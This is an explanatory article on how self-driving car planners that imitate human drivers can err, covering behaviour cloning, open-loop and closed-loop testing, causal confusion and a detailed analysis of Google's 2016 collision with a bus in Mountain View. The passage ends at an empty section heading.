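# Why self-driving cars that imitate human drivers make errors people would avoid

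## How a self-driving car comes to copy human drivers

Much of the software that controls a self-driving car copies what human drivers do, which can produce errors that look foolish to an observer. For example, people keep close to the curb before a right turn. A car that does the same can get blocked by something like sandbags around a storm drain while other traffic fills the space it just left.

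A Google test car was in roughly that position in February 2016, shortly before it touched the side of a passing bus. Knowing which part of the software contains a sensible habit, and how the habit got there, helps explain how it can lead to a collision like this.

### One right turn, from sensors to steering

Suppose the car is driving along a boulevard, in a right-hand lane wide enough for two lines of traffic, and its route turns right at the next lights. The car first has to detect what is around it. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, describes what each sensor does. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the shape of the surroundings. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed. A stored map shows what the car can expect to find at that spot.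 The car combines all this into a list of objects: a bus some way behind, a pedestrian at the corner and something low beside the gutter.

A prediction model then estimates what other road users will do next, such as whether the bus will pass on the left or slow down, and whether the pedestrian will wait or step out. The planner uses these estimates to choose the car's speed and path, including its lane position (how far left or right it drives within the lane). The control software then converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats continuously, so the plan can change as the bus gets closer.

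Developers traditionally built these parts separately. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that this gives each part a clear job and lets engineers trace a failure to a particular part. The approach is weakest where the parts connect, because a prediction model can score well on its own test and still produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. Many current systems therefore train several parts together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component both predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates paths for the car.

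Prediction and planning remain different jobs even then. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that a prediction model is a passive observer. If it misjudges the bus, the wrong forecast doesn't move the car by itself, whereas a mistake by the planner does.

### Two ways to copy a driver

Engineers can watch how people drive, pick out a habit and build it into the planner. Google did this with right turns. Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), one of the project's monthly reports, explains why. A turning car often has to wait for pedestrians, and if it waits in the middle of a wide lane, "annoyed traffic stacks up behind you". Drivers who hug the curb let other cars pass on the left. A few weeks before the collision, the engineers began giving the car the ability to do the same. The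 report does not specify how much of this behavior they coded by hand, but they chose the habit deliberately and knew what it was for.

The alternative is to record people driving and adjust a neural network until its output matches what they did. If the recorded drivers hug the curb before right turns, the network will tend to do so too, without anyone having to identify that habit. It will also learn habits that no engineer noticed or would have chosen.

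The difference between hand-written and learned behaviour matters most when something goes wrong. Engineers can look up a hand-written rule, such as one that moves the car to the right before a right turn if the lane is wide enough. If the car gets stuck behind sandbags, an engineer can find the missing condition and add it. A trained network has no such rule to edit, so its developers have to change the recordings or the training and then check what else changed. Some systems combine the two, with a network generating a possible path and hand-written rules limiting it, so "hand-written" and "learned" describe particular behaviours better than whole cars.

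A policy is the rule that turns what a self-driving car senses into a path or a control command. Engineers can write a policy that copies human drivers, or the policy can be learned from data. A demonstration is a recording of a human driver's situation and what the driver did in it. Imitation learning means training a policy to do what the demonstrations show, so the term doesn't cover policies that engineers write by hand.

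*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study of learned planners by Waymo researchers, used demonstrations from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second pieces with 15 snapshots a second. Each snapshot describes the car and its surroundings as measured by the car's sensing software, and the network's inputs include the other vehicles, the shape of the road, the traffic lights and the route. The recordings gave the car's positions, so the researchers calculated the steering and acceleration that would have produced them. The data doesn't include why a driver moved over or what the driver expected a bus to do.

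### What behaviour cloning optimises

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It fits the policy to the recorded action in each recorded situation. Lu and colleagues write its objective, the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible, like this:

E [ log π(a | s) ], with (s, a) drawn from D

Here D is the collection of demonstrations, split into pairs of a situation s (researchers usually call it a "state") and the action a that the human took in it. The policy is π, and π(a | s) is the probability it gives to action a in situation s. E is the expected value, in practice the average over all the recorded pairs.

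The logarithm is there for convenience. As Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains, the underlying question is how probable the human's recorded actions would be if the policy had been choosing. Treating the pairs as independent, one answers it by multiplying the probabilities together. Logarithms turn that long product into a sum without changing which policy comes out best. Suppose a recorded driver eased to the right at some moment. A policy that gave this action a probability of 0.5 scores about −0.7 for the pair, and one that gave it 0.05 scores about −3.0. Training shifts the network's internal weights toward the better score, over and over, across the whole collection. (The independence is a fiction, since each moment of a drive follows from the one before.)

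When the action is a number, such as a steering angle or a lane position one second ahead, the objective takes an even plainer form. Let the policy output a best guess μ(s), surrounded by a bell curve of fixed width σ. Then

log π(a | s) = −(a − μ(s))² / 2σ² + a constant

and making the left side large is the same as making the squared distance between the policy's guess and the human's action small.

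The training loss does not account for collisions, curbs, injuries or property damage. A predicted path 30 centimetres to the left of the human's gets the same penalty as one 30 centimetres to the right, even when a bus is overtaking on the left and the right is clear. Averaging the errors makes this worse, because a thousand uneventful turns together count a thousand times as much as one turn with sandbags in the way.

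The recorded drivers nearly always avoided collisions, so a cloned policy that matches them closely will also avoid collisions in similar situations. But it learns to do this only by copying them. Lu and colleagues note that training never explicitly teaches such a policy what makes a response risky, and that it may therefore respond unpredictably in dangerous situations that are rare in the data.

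### Why developers imitate all the same

Recordings of human driving are plentiful. NVIDIA, the chip maker, trained its driving model Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of them. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) estimates that the company probably selected those hours from more than a million. Smaller groups can also train models this way. KE:SAI released a camera-only policy, with its data and code, whose entire training takes less than a day on a single machine with eight processors.

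Good driving is also very hard to capture in written rules. Raquel Urtasun, who runs the self-driving company Waabi, argues in Observer's *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026) that a few people cannot possibly write rules for everything the system has to do. She is selling an alternative and also objects to gathering billions of miles of road data, but few developers of learned planners would disagree with her about hand-written rules. Scoring good driving is not much easier. Lu and colleagues call the design of a numerical reward for driving an open challenge, and a demonstration avoids this problem by showing the behaviour directly.

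Copying people also helps because other road users expect cars to behave in familiar ways. A policy trained on rewards alone may be "technically safe but unnatural", in the words of Lu and colleagues, and may struggle to make progress where drivers have to coordinate. Google had its cars hug the curb for the same reason. Waymo's 2016 report calls the habit a social norm, because a car that waits to turn in the middle of a wide lane holds up everyone behind it. The case for copying people is strong, and it applies to hand-built habits as much as to learned ones.

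The first well-known system already showed the saving in labour. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Training took half an hour, whereas colleagues had spent many months programming conventional software to a similar standard. The network learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the correct direction, and not yet from a human driver. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) reports that a second version learned in about five minutes by imitating a person steering the van, then drove at up to 20 miles per hour. Guan and colleagues describe the systems that followed. PilotNet did the same job on real roads with a modern image-recognition network. Conditional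 imitation learning added a navigation command, because the same view of a junction can call for a left turn or a right. ChauffeurNet added artificially disturbed drives to its training, and UniAD trained detection, prediction and planning together, with the final path as the goal. By the end of 2025, a large model trained together in this way was driving Waymo's commercial fleet, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* observes that Tesla's cars work similarly. Waymo says that it used to rely heavily on recordings of human driving and that its driverless mileage now far exceeds them. Most end-to-end systems still learn from human driving logs, according to *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026), which presents one whose driving comes instead from reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a numerical reward.

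### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

How well these planners seem to perform depends heavily on how they are tested. An open-loop test compares the policy's output with a recorded human drive, without letting the policy drive. The tester asks the policy for a plan at one recorded moment, scores it, and moves on to the next recorded moment regardless of the plan, so the policy never faces the consequences of its choices. A closed-loop test lets the policy drive, in simulation or on the road, and deal with the results of its own actions. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of one popular benchmark, acknowledges that open-loop testing takes few resources and needs no simulator.

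If the policy steers slightly wide in the earlier right-turn example, an open-loop test records a small error, and the next frame puts the car back on the human's line. In a closed-loop test the car stays wide, and the policy has to steer from a view that few recordings contain, which is how the problem known as covariate shift begins. NVIDIA gives the example of a car that changes lanes during a replay, where the vehicle alongside may continue on its recorded path without reacting. Guan and colleagues add that open-loop scores can also be too harsh, because they often penalise a path that differs from the human's but is just as good.

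Models can do far better at planning turns than at driving them. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared results on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, with driving in three photorealistic simulators built from real recordings. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan for qualities such as safety and progress, which is more demanding than a plain comparison with the human path, but the model still never drives. On NAVSIM's turns, four leading models produced successful plans in 86 to 95% of cases. When the same models had to drive turns themselves, they passed between 9 and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88 to 100%.

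Across the six released models in the study, failed turns most often ended with the car running off the road or hitting something beside it. Only about a tenth of failures were collisions with other vehicles in which the model was at fault. Unfamiliar simulators probably explain some of the shortfall, because models passed 64% of turns on average on the simulator their developers had used and 36% on the others, but even 64% is far below the human rate.

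Open-loop scores do give some indication of closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published NAVSIM results with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in a simulated world, for the eight methods that had both. The two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90, although some methods swapped places. In earlier work, simple distance from the human path, the measure closest to what behaviour cloning optimises, had shown no reliable relation to closed-loop driving. Eight methods is a small sample, and a ranking only indicates which planner is likely to drive better than another. The models that Gao and colleagues tested scored near the top on NAVSIM, but most of them failed more turns than they passed.

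## The 2016 collision between a Google car and a bus

On the afternoon of 14 February 2016, Google's self-driving software was driving a Lexus SUV east on El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, with a test driver behind the wheel, as state law required. Near the junction with Castro Street, the car pulled out from the curb and hit the side of a city bus. The collision injured nobody, but it was the first for which Google accepted that its car had made a mistake.

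Google described the collision in an accident report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and in the project's monthly report for February, which Waymo still publishes. Insurance Journal's *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash* (2016) dates the accident report to 23 February. Cameras on the bus also filmed the collision, and the transit agency later released the footage to the Associated Press.

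### What happened at Castro Street

El Camino Real had three lanes in each direction, and many of its right-hand lanes were wide enough for two lines of traffic. Google's cars had started keeping close to the curb before right turns only a few weeks before the collision. According to the DMV report quoted in *Watch Google's Self-Driving Car Hit a Bus* (Crowe, 2016), the Lexus signalled that it would turn right on red at Castro Street and moved to the right-hand side of its lane. It stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path.

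When the light turned green, a few cars going straight on passed the Lexus before it began moving back toward the centre of the lane to get around the sandbags. A bus was approaching from behind. The test driver saw it in the left mirror and believed it would stop or slow down. About three seconds later the Lexus touched the side of the bus. The Lexus was moving at less than 2 mph and the bus at about 15 mph.

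*Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (Pritchard, 2016) adds details from the footage and photographs. The obstacle was two small black sandbags, one on either side of the drain. The bus was not much more than a car's length behind a large GMC Yukon. The impact crumpled the left front of the Lexus, flattened a tyre and tore off a radar unit, which ended up wedged between two of the bus's doors. The Lexus needed a tow. Damage to the bus came to between $2,000 and $3,000.

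Google gave different reasons in its two documents for the car's move to the right. It wrote in the monthly report that the car moved over to let other drivers pass, and in the accident report that it did so to pass traffic stopped at the lights in the same lane. Both can be true, because a car at the curb can let some drivers by and pass others. But a car that passes a queue ends up beside vehicles that will all set off when the light changes. If something then blocks the curb, the car needs the drivers it has just passed, or those coming up behind them, to make room.

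### One lane that works as two

Drivers used the single marked lane as two, keeping left to go straight and keeping to the curb to turn right. The self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton (2016), in *Google's crash is a very positive sign*, calls this common on such roads. Some of the extra width was probably parking space. According to the City of Mountain View's *El Camino Real Pavement Rehabilitation and ADA Improvements Project*, the state has since repaved the road and used the former parking space for protected bike lanes.

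Drivers used the marked lane as two, so the Lexus had to merge to return to the centre of the lane. On most roads, a painted line shows where a merge happens. A driver crossing the line knows to wait for a space, and drivers on the other side know where to look for someone coming in. At Castro Street, no line separated the two vehicles, which were in the same marked lane throughout.

That left two reasonable ways to decide who should give way. In a single lane, a driver behind slows down for the vehicle in front, and Google said its software predicted that the bus would yield because the Lexus was ahead of it. If the lane is treated as two, the Lexus had left the moving line and had to wait until it could rejoin. The bus driver's behaviour fits this second reading, as does that of the drivers who had just gone past.

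California law is more accommodating to two lines of cars in such a space than Templeton argues. In Templeton's view, the law treats the space as one lane and does not provide for a merge inside it. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) requires drivers to approach a right turn "as close as practicable" to the right-hand curb, so the habit that Google copied is close to a legal duty. The rules in force at the time, in Justia's *2016 California Code* (2016), also let drivers in business and residential districts pass on the right if the unobstructed pavement was wide enough for two lines of moving vehicles, though the pavement at the storm drain was obstructed. Outside those districts, the road also needed clear markings for the two lines, which implies that markings were not required inside them.

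Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 22107* also applies to the move back to the left, however the lanes are counted. Under it, a driver may not move left or right until it is reasonably safe to do so, and must signal if the move may affect another vehicle. In the accident report, Google mentions a signal for the right turn but none for the move back.

A commenter on Templeton's article blamed the bus driver, arguing that California lets vehicles share a lane and that a driver who overtakes must do so safely. Templeton replied that two vehicles can share a lane only if both fit, and that the sandbags had temporarily narrowed this lane.

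Whether both fitted is exactly where the car's software and the bus driver seem to have differed. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, discussed the crash in March 2016 at South by Southwest, a conference in Austin. CIO's *Google explains why its self-driving car crashed into that bus* reports that the car had estimated that the bus did not have enough space to get through, and so assumed that the bus driver would stop. According to Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car hit a bus*, Urmson said that the bus driver saw plenty of room to pass. (This is Urmson's account of the driver's view, not the driver's own.)

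Both judgements could have been right, because the available space depended on what the Lexus did next. A city bus is typically about 2.6 metres wide and a Lexus of this kind about 1.9 metres, so they need at least 4.5 metres to fit side by side, plus some clearance. While the Lexus was stationary at the curb, the bus could get past, as several cars had just done, but there was less space once the Lexus angled outward around the sandbags. A driver who expected the Lexus to stay put would think the bus could pass, while software that accounted for the Lexus's planned move would calculate that the road was too narrow.

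### The last three seconds

The speeds and the three-second interval in the accident report give a rough estimate of how far each vehicle moved. The bus was travelling at 15 mph (6.7 metres per second), so it covered about 20 metres in three seconds if it held that speed. The Lexus started from a standstill and moved at most 2.7 metres if it never exceeded 2 mph (0.9 metres per second).

Stopping the bus would have taken slightly more than those 20 metres. Suppose that the bus driver needed 1.5 seconds to react and then braked gently, at 2 metres per second squared, to protect any standing passengers. Neither figure comes from the accident report; both are assumptions. The stopping distance is the distance covered before braking plus the distance covered while braking:

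6.7 × 1.5 + 6.7² / (2 × 2) ≈ 10 + 11 = 21 metres

The bus driver had even less room, because the Lexus hit the side of the bus after the front had passed the point of contact. Three seconds before the collision, the front was therefore less than 20 metres from that point. A driver who began to react then and braked gently could not have stopped in time. Harder braking might have been enough, since braking at 4 metres per second squared reduces the stopping distance to about 16 metres, but it is rougher on passengers.

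Braking gently would not have helped the bus driver much either. On the same assumptions, the bus would have spent the first 1.5 seconds at full speed and the next 1.5 seconds braking. After three seconds, it would have been only about two metres behind where it actually was. The Lexus would probably still have hit the side of the bus, a little closer to the front.

The space in front of the bus was too short for the Lexus to use unless the bus slowed down. Suppose the space was 6 metres long and the Yukon was also travelling at 15 mph. The space would then pass any fixed point on the road in 0.9 seconds, in which time a car at 2 mph moves 0.8 metres. Moving into a space in traffic, often relying on another driver to slow down, is called gap-taking. The planned move was therefore a case of gap-taking that depended entirely on the bus driver slowing down.

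The Lexus, by contrast, was moving at 2 mph and could have stopped in about 20 centimetres by braking at 2 metres per second squared. A test driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have added about 1.3 metres. The software would have added much less, since CIO reports that Google's cars updated their predictions ten times a second. Templeton could not see why the Lexus continued the merge once the bus failed to yield.

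Part of the answer may be that the software had little time to tell whether the bus was yielding. If it allowed the bus driver 1.5 seconds to react, a bus that was about to yield would have looked the same as one that wasn't for the first half of the three-second interval. Half a second later, a gently braking bus would have slowed only from 15 mph to about 13 mph. That left roughly a second to notice that the bus wasn't slowing and stop the Lexus, including just under half a second for braking. On these assumptions, the car could still have stopped barely in time, but only if its software kept checking whether the bus was slowing.

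Urmson gave a different explanation shortly after the crash. *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (Pritchard, 2016) quotes him as saying that the team had tracked the bus and expected it to slow down, and that "there was some momentum involved" once the car had started to pull out. A car moving at less than walking pace has very little momentum, so this doesn't explain much. Urmson also believed that the Lexus was moving before the bus began to pass it. That is possible, since the front of the bus may have been well behind the Lexus three seconds before contact. But if so, the Lexus kept moving while the bus drew alongside.

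### The causes

Several things had to go wrong together for the collision to happen. The earliest cause was the car's habit of keeping close to the curb, which worked as intended until the car reached the drain. If the car had waited in the middle of the lane, it would not have had to merge.

No published account shows that the car learned this habit from recordings of human drivers. According to Business Insider, Urmson explained that the cars were originally programmed to stay in their lanes for turns and were then "taught" that most people move right when there is room. "Taught" could mean that engineers wrote a rule by hand or that they trained a network. The crash is therefore good evidence about what can happen when a car copies a human habit, but not about behaviour cloning in particular.

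The habit became a problem when the Lexus reached the sandbags, which were low, dark and close to the gutter. The car detected them and stopped without touching them. A person might have noticed them from further back and stayed in the queue, or might have driven up to them and stopped as the Lexus did. The crash reports don't establish which is more likely.

After stopping, the Lexus could still have avoided a collision by staying where it was until the bus had gone. It moved because its software predicted that the bus would yield, and this prediction was the immediate cause of the collision. Google gave two reasons for the prediction: the Lexus was ahead, and the bus had too little room to pass. Both reasons concern the vehicles' positions and leave out how the situation looked to the bus driver, who was approaching a car that had stopped at the curb while others went past it. Templeton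 thinks the driver probably decided that the Lexus was stuck. If so, the pause that let the other cars through also made the Lexus's next move harder for the driver to predict. Predictions about who will yield can fail in other ways too, and a car that depends on them needs a way to recover when they do.

The test driver was the last safeguard and did not intervene. Google wrote that the test driver had been watching the bus and also expected it to slow or stop. This is the best evidence that the software's prediction was not absurd, since a trained person watching the same bus expected the same thing. The evidence is limited because Google is the only source for what the test driver believed, and because someone supervising a car looks for a reason to stop it rather than a reason to pull out. A driver in full control might have waited for the bus.

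### Who was responsible

"We clearly bear some responsibility," Google wrote, because there would have been no collision if its car had not moved. The same is true of the bus, so this reason is weak on its own. The stronger reason is that the bus was going straight on and the Lexus changed its path. Urmson told Pritchard that fault in the case was "not black and white".

The company also described the crash as a misunderstanding of the kind that human drivers have "on the road every day". Drivers do misjudge one another, and the test driver's mistake supports the comparison. But the remark doesn't show how often people make this particular mistake with a bus, or how often they notice in time to brake, which would take crash statistics rather than a single case.

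The Santa Clara Valley Transportation Authority, which ran the bus, reviewed the footage and concluded that its driver was not responsible. Consumer Watchdog's *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Public Bus Near Mountain View Headquarters*, a copy of a newspaper report by Ethan Baron, quotes the agency's spokeswoman, Stacey Hendler Ross: "The bus doesn't stop in an instant." The stopping distances above support her point. But the agency had an interest in the outcome, and when Pritchard reported its conclusion in March, an independent claims adjuster had not yet decided who was liable. The police had not investigated. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Self-Driving Car In Fender-Bender With VTA Bus*, which reproduces a *San Francisco Chronicle* report, they did not attend and nobody assigned fault.

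Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit that campaigned for stricter rules on self-driving cars, saw the crash as proof that the technology could not cope with everyday driving. In the group's *Google Robot Car Sideswipes Bus On Valentines Day*, John Simpson, who led its work on the subject, called for police to investigate every crash involving a self-driving car and for the release of all video and technical data. The group also wanted California to require a human driver who could take over, which Google opposed.

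The crash supports the demand for data more than the demand for a driver, because the Lexus already had a driver who could take over, and that driver let the merge go ahead. Google had reported 69 cases over 15 months in which its test drivers intervened because they saw a problem, and 272 in which the software handed over control. A human backup helps only when the person recognises the danger, and in this crash the test driver made the same mistake as the software.

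The group had a stronger case when it asked for data. Simpson complained that Google's official account was a single paragraph. Neither that account nor the monthly report mentions how short the space in front of the bus was, which became public only because the transit agency released its footage. Consumer Watchdog then demanded Google's own video in *Bus Video & Photos Show Google Self-Driving Car At Fault* (2016). The car's recordings could show when the software predicted that the bus would yield, and whether it changed that prediction before contact. State law required Google to keep the data from before and after a collision, but not to publish the video.

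Templeton welcomed the crash as a sign of progress. He argued that Google was starting to deal with the unwritten negotiations that driving depends on, and that a car that always gives way cannot get through busy traffic. He expected some dents and thought that mistakes about who yields would rarely injure anyone, as long as they involved nothing smaller than a car. That is plausible for the people in a Lexus moving at 2 mph, but less so for the 15 passengers on the bus, because a bus driver who brakes hard to avoid a merging car can throw passengers off their feet even without a collision.

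Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving vehicles, told Baron that the crash left him neither more nor less optimistic, and that nobody had yet shown the technology to be ready for a wide range of conditions. One slow collision is poor evidence of how safe a fleet is, but it is more useful for showing how a particular decision went wrong.

### What Google changed

Google replayed the incident and thousands of variations on it in its simulator, and revised its software. According to the monthly report, the main change was that the cars would treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than other vehicles. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, quotes Urmson as saying that the team had "implemented 3,500 new tests" to prevent a repeat. Motor Authority gives the same number but describes the tests as planned, while *Google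 at SXSW* (Korosec, 2016) reports 3,500 hours of tests. These are most likely different versions of one remark, and the direct quotation is the best guide to it.

A large set of tests can catch a fault that returns after a later software update, and varying the replay helps check that a fix works for more than one arrangement of vehicles. But if the simulated bus driver brakes too readily, the car will pass tests that it would fail on the road. Urmson still expected crashes after the changes, telling the audience in Austin that there would be another day like 14 February and that some would be worse.

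The change to the predictions addressed the most immediate cause of the collision. A bus is heavy, slow to stop and often full of standing people, so it makes sense to expect less cooperation from its driver. But a bus driver who thinks a car is stuck has another reason to keep going, and a rule based on vehicle size does not cover the driver of a small hatchback, who could think the same. Google also did not announce any change to the curb-hugging, so a car that met another blocked drain would still have to merge back into traffic.

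## Copying where people drive in a lane without their reasons

Google's engineers wanted their cars to keep close to the curb before a right turn so that other drivers could pass. A policy trained on recordings learns the position but not the reason for it, and a driver's lane position can have several reasons at once. Someone driving a metre further left than usual may be leaving room for a cyclist or avoiding broken glass. The driver of a wide van has to position it differently from a hatchback. A driver about to turn right normally moves right, but may hold back after a glance from someone waiting to pull out of a side street.

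A recording of a drive shows the car's position in the lane but omits some of the driver's reasons for it. For example, the sensors may not have detected broken glass that the driver moved over to avoid. Even if they did, the policy may work from a summary of the scene that lists vehicles, lanes and traffic lights but not debris.

### What a policy learns when a reason is missing

The human action can be written as

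a = f(s, u)

where s is the situation as the policy receives it, and u is everything else the driver responded to. Behaviour cloning has only s to work with, so it has to find one answer for all the different values of u that occurred alongside the same s. If training minimises the squared distance from the human's action, that answer is the average:

μ(s) = E [ f(s, u) | s ]

In words, the policy learns the average of what people did in situations that look identical in its input.

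Averaging is often harmless and can even help. If u is only a driver's tendency to wander a few centimetres within the lane, the average is steadier than any single driver. Averaging becomes a problem when u also determines which position is safe.

In an invented example, drivers approaching a right turn keep the centre of the car 1.3 metres from the curb when it is clear, and 3.3 metres from it when sandbags reach 1.5 metres out. The car is 1.9 metres wide, so its right side is 0.95 metres from its centre, and the drivers clear the sandbags by 0.85 metres. Suppose that half of the recorded turns had sandbags, but the policy's input does not include them.

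At the average position of 2.3 metres, the right side of the car is 1.35 metres from the curb, so the car clips the sandbags by 15 centimetres. No driver in the recordings chose this position, but it gets the best training score because it has the lowest average squared error. The policy is off by one metre every time, which gives an average squared error of 1. If it copied either group of drivers exactly, it would be right half the time and off by two metres the other half, which gives an average squared error of 2. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

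The result also depends on how common sandbags are. If a share p of the recorded turns had them, the policy settles at 1.3 + 2p metres. The centre of the car has to be at least 2.45 metres out to clear the sandbags, so the policy avoids them only if they were in more than 57% of the turns. If one turn in a hundred had sandbags, which is closer to real life, the policy would drive at 1.32 metres and hit them.

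A policy that picks the most common position instead of the average does no better. If most of the recordings show clear curbs, it picks 1.3 metres and hits the sandbags.

Some newer planners can represent several distinct paths without blending them. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, built one with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. When they ran it repeatedly at a junction without giving it the route, it produced clearly separate left turns, right turns and straight paths. When they supplied the route, which was the hidden reason here, it turned left as instructed. In the sandbag example, a planner like this would learn both positions correctly but have no basis for choosing between them. If it chose at random, it would hit the sandbags in half of the turns that had them.

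Averaging can cause errors even when the obstacle is clearly visible. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may pass an obstacle on either side, and that a policy that averages their paths follows neither. In that case, the recording lacks the driver's choice of side.

### When a perfect copy still fails

Not all missing information ruins imitation, though the sandbag example might suggest it does. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) works out when it does. Its main example uses drone recordings of highway traffic. Drivers adjust their speed partly by watching the tail lights of the car in front. The drone captures the position and speed of both cars, but not the lights.

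They reduce this to a model in which every quantity is either 0 or 1. The driver takes both the traffic and the tail light into account, so he always acts correctly and scores 1. The light is on half the time, regardless of the traffic visible from above. In the drone's data, the driver therefore seems to choose at random between two actions. A policy that reproduces those frequencies perfectly will also choose at random, so it matches the light only half the time and scores 0.5 on average.

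Zhang and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning matches the driver's performance if the policy has all the information the driver used and no other hidden factor influences both the driver's action and the result. They also prove that the policy can match the driver with less information, provided its inputs account for every connection between the action and the result other than the effects of the action itself. If the tail light influenced the driver but did not otherwise affect the result, the policy could ignore it and perform just as well. This condition formalises the difference between a driver's harmless wandering in the lane and a swerve around sandbags, where the reason for the movement affects the result.

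An extra input can therefore make a copy worse. In a second highway example, Zhang and colleagues added a car on the left, whose driver responded to the tail light and the weather. The weather also affected the result but was missing from the data. A policy that used only the speed of the car in front reproduced the expert's results almost exactly, with a difference of 0.002 between their score distributions. When the policy also used the left-hand car's braking, the difference rose to 0.294, because reacting to that car tied the policy's speed to the weather in a way that the expert had not.

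To apply these conditions, an engineer needs a diagram of what causes what, which is hard to draw confidently for a city street. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) took the more practical approach of changing the demonstrator. They worked in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the usual demonstrator is a program that can access the exact state of the simulated world. It brakes for road users that the student policy's sensors cannot detect, and it leaves small safety margins because it has the precise speed of every vehicle. Some of this driving therefore has no basis in the student's inputs.

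The researchers rewrote the demonstrator so that it ignored road users outside the student's camera view, relied less on exact speeds, and slowed down at night and in heavy rain. Then they trained the same student network on the same amount of driving by the revised demonstrator. The student's score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on two-kilometre routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on 150-metre routes. The demonstrator's performance stayed the same, so the student's improvement did not come from copying a better driver.

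Some of the gain may have come from the demonstrator's caution. Imperfect copying is safer when the demonstrator leaves wider margins, regardless of what the student can detect. The experiment changed both factors at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that an upcoming turn can be a reason the student is missing. Their demonstrator had the whole route, while the student had only a single target point ahead. When that point was in the next lane, the student steered hard toward it and ignored surrounding traffic. Giving the student the previous and following points too raised its score from 87.3 to 89.3 on the short routes. The gain on the long routes, from 40.7 to 42.1, was smaller than the variation between training runs.

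Developers can't make human drivers respond only to what a car's sensors detect. They can add sensors and inputs to a policy trained on human driving, but with more signals available, the policy may learn to rely on the wrong ones.

### Causal confusion

Causal confusion means learning to act on a signal that accompanies the right action in the data but is not the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two hypothetical networks that learn to brake from the same drives. One receives only the view of the road. The other also receives a view of the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking so well in the recordings, this second network learns to brake when the light is on. This is useless on the road, because the light only comes on once the car is already braking.

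The shortcut scores well because a driver's action rarely changes from one snapshot to the next. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds and the recording has 15 snapshots a second. In 44 of the 45 braking snapshots, the driver was already braking one snapshot earlier. A policy that repeats the previous action gets those 44 right and gets only the first wrong, when the driver noticed the pedestrian.

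A policy can take the same shortcut with lane position. A car moving toward the curb in one snapshot is usually still moving toward it in the next, so the policy can predict the driver's path well by continuing the current motion, without using the driver's reason for moving over.

De Haan and colleagues used the dashboard light only as an illustration and ran their experiments on simpler tasks: getting an underpowered car up a hill, making a simulated robot hop, and playing three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave some an extra input that showed the demonstrator's previous action. In the Atari games, this input was a small symbol on the screen.

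All the networks predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly on examples held back from training. As the number of demonstrations grew, the networks without the extra input approached the demonstrator's scores in the tasks, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In the game Pong, the networks with the extra input predicted the demonstrator's actions better but played worse, so an open-loop test would have ranked them above the networks that played better.

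The evidence on driving in the same paper comes from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Adding the car's past path to the input improved predictions of held-out driving. But when the policy drove, it covered only 54% of the distance that it covered without the past path, and it needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3. Collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, although these counts varied so much that the rise is weak evidence on its own. (ChauffeurNet's developers also had trouble with past motion as an input.)

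De Haan and colleagues propose finding the true reasons by experiment. They train one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then let it act with different subsets to see which earn the highest reward. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. They did not test the method on driving, where a trial run with the wrong inputs may end in a crash, so the trials would have to take place in a simulator.

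In the dashboard example, the network relies on the light even though the pedestrian is in full view, whereas the drone's recordings don't show a tail light at all. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers both in one framework by treating the hazard that made the driver brake as the hidden cause of both the braking and the dashboard light. The difference still matters to an engineer because a better camera could capture the missing tail light but would not stop a network from relying on the dashboard light.

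### When the car's own speed becomes a shortcut

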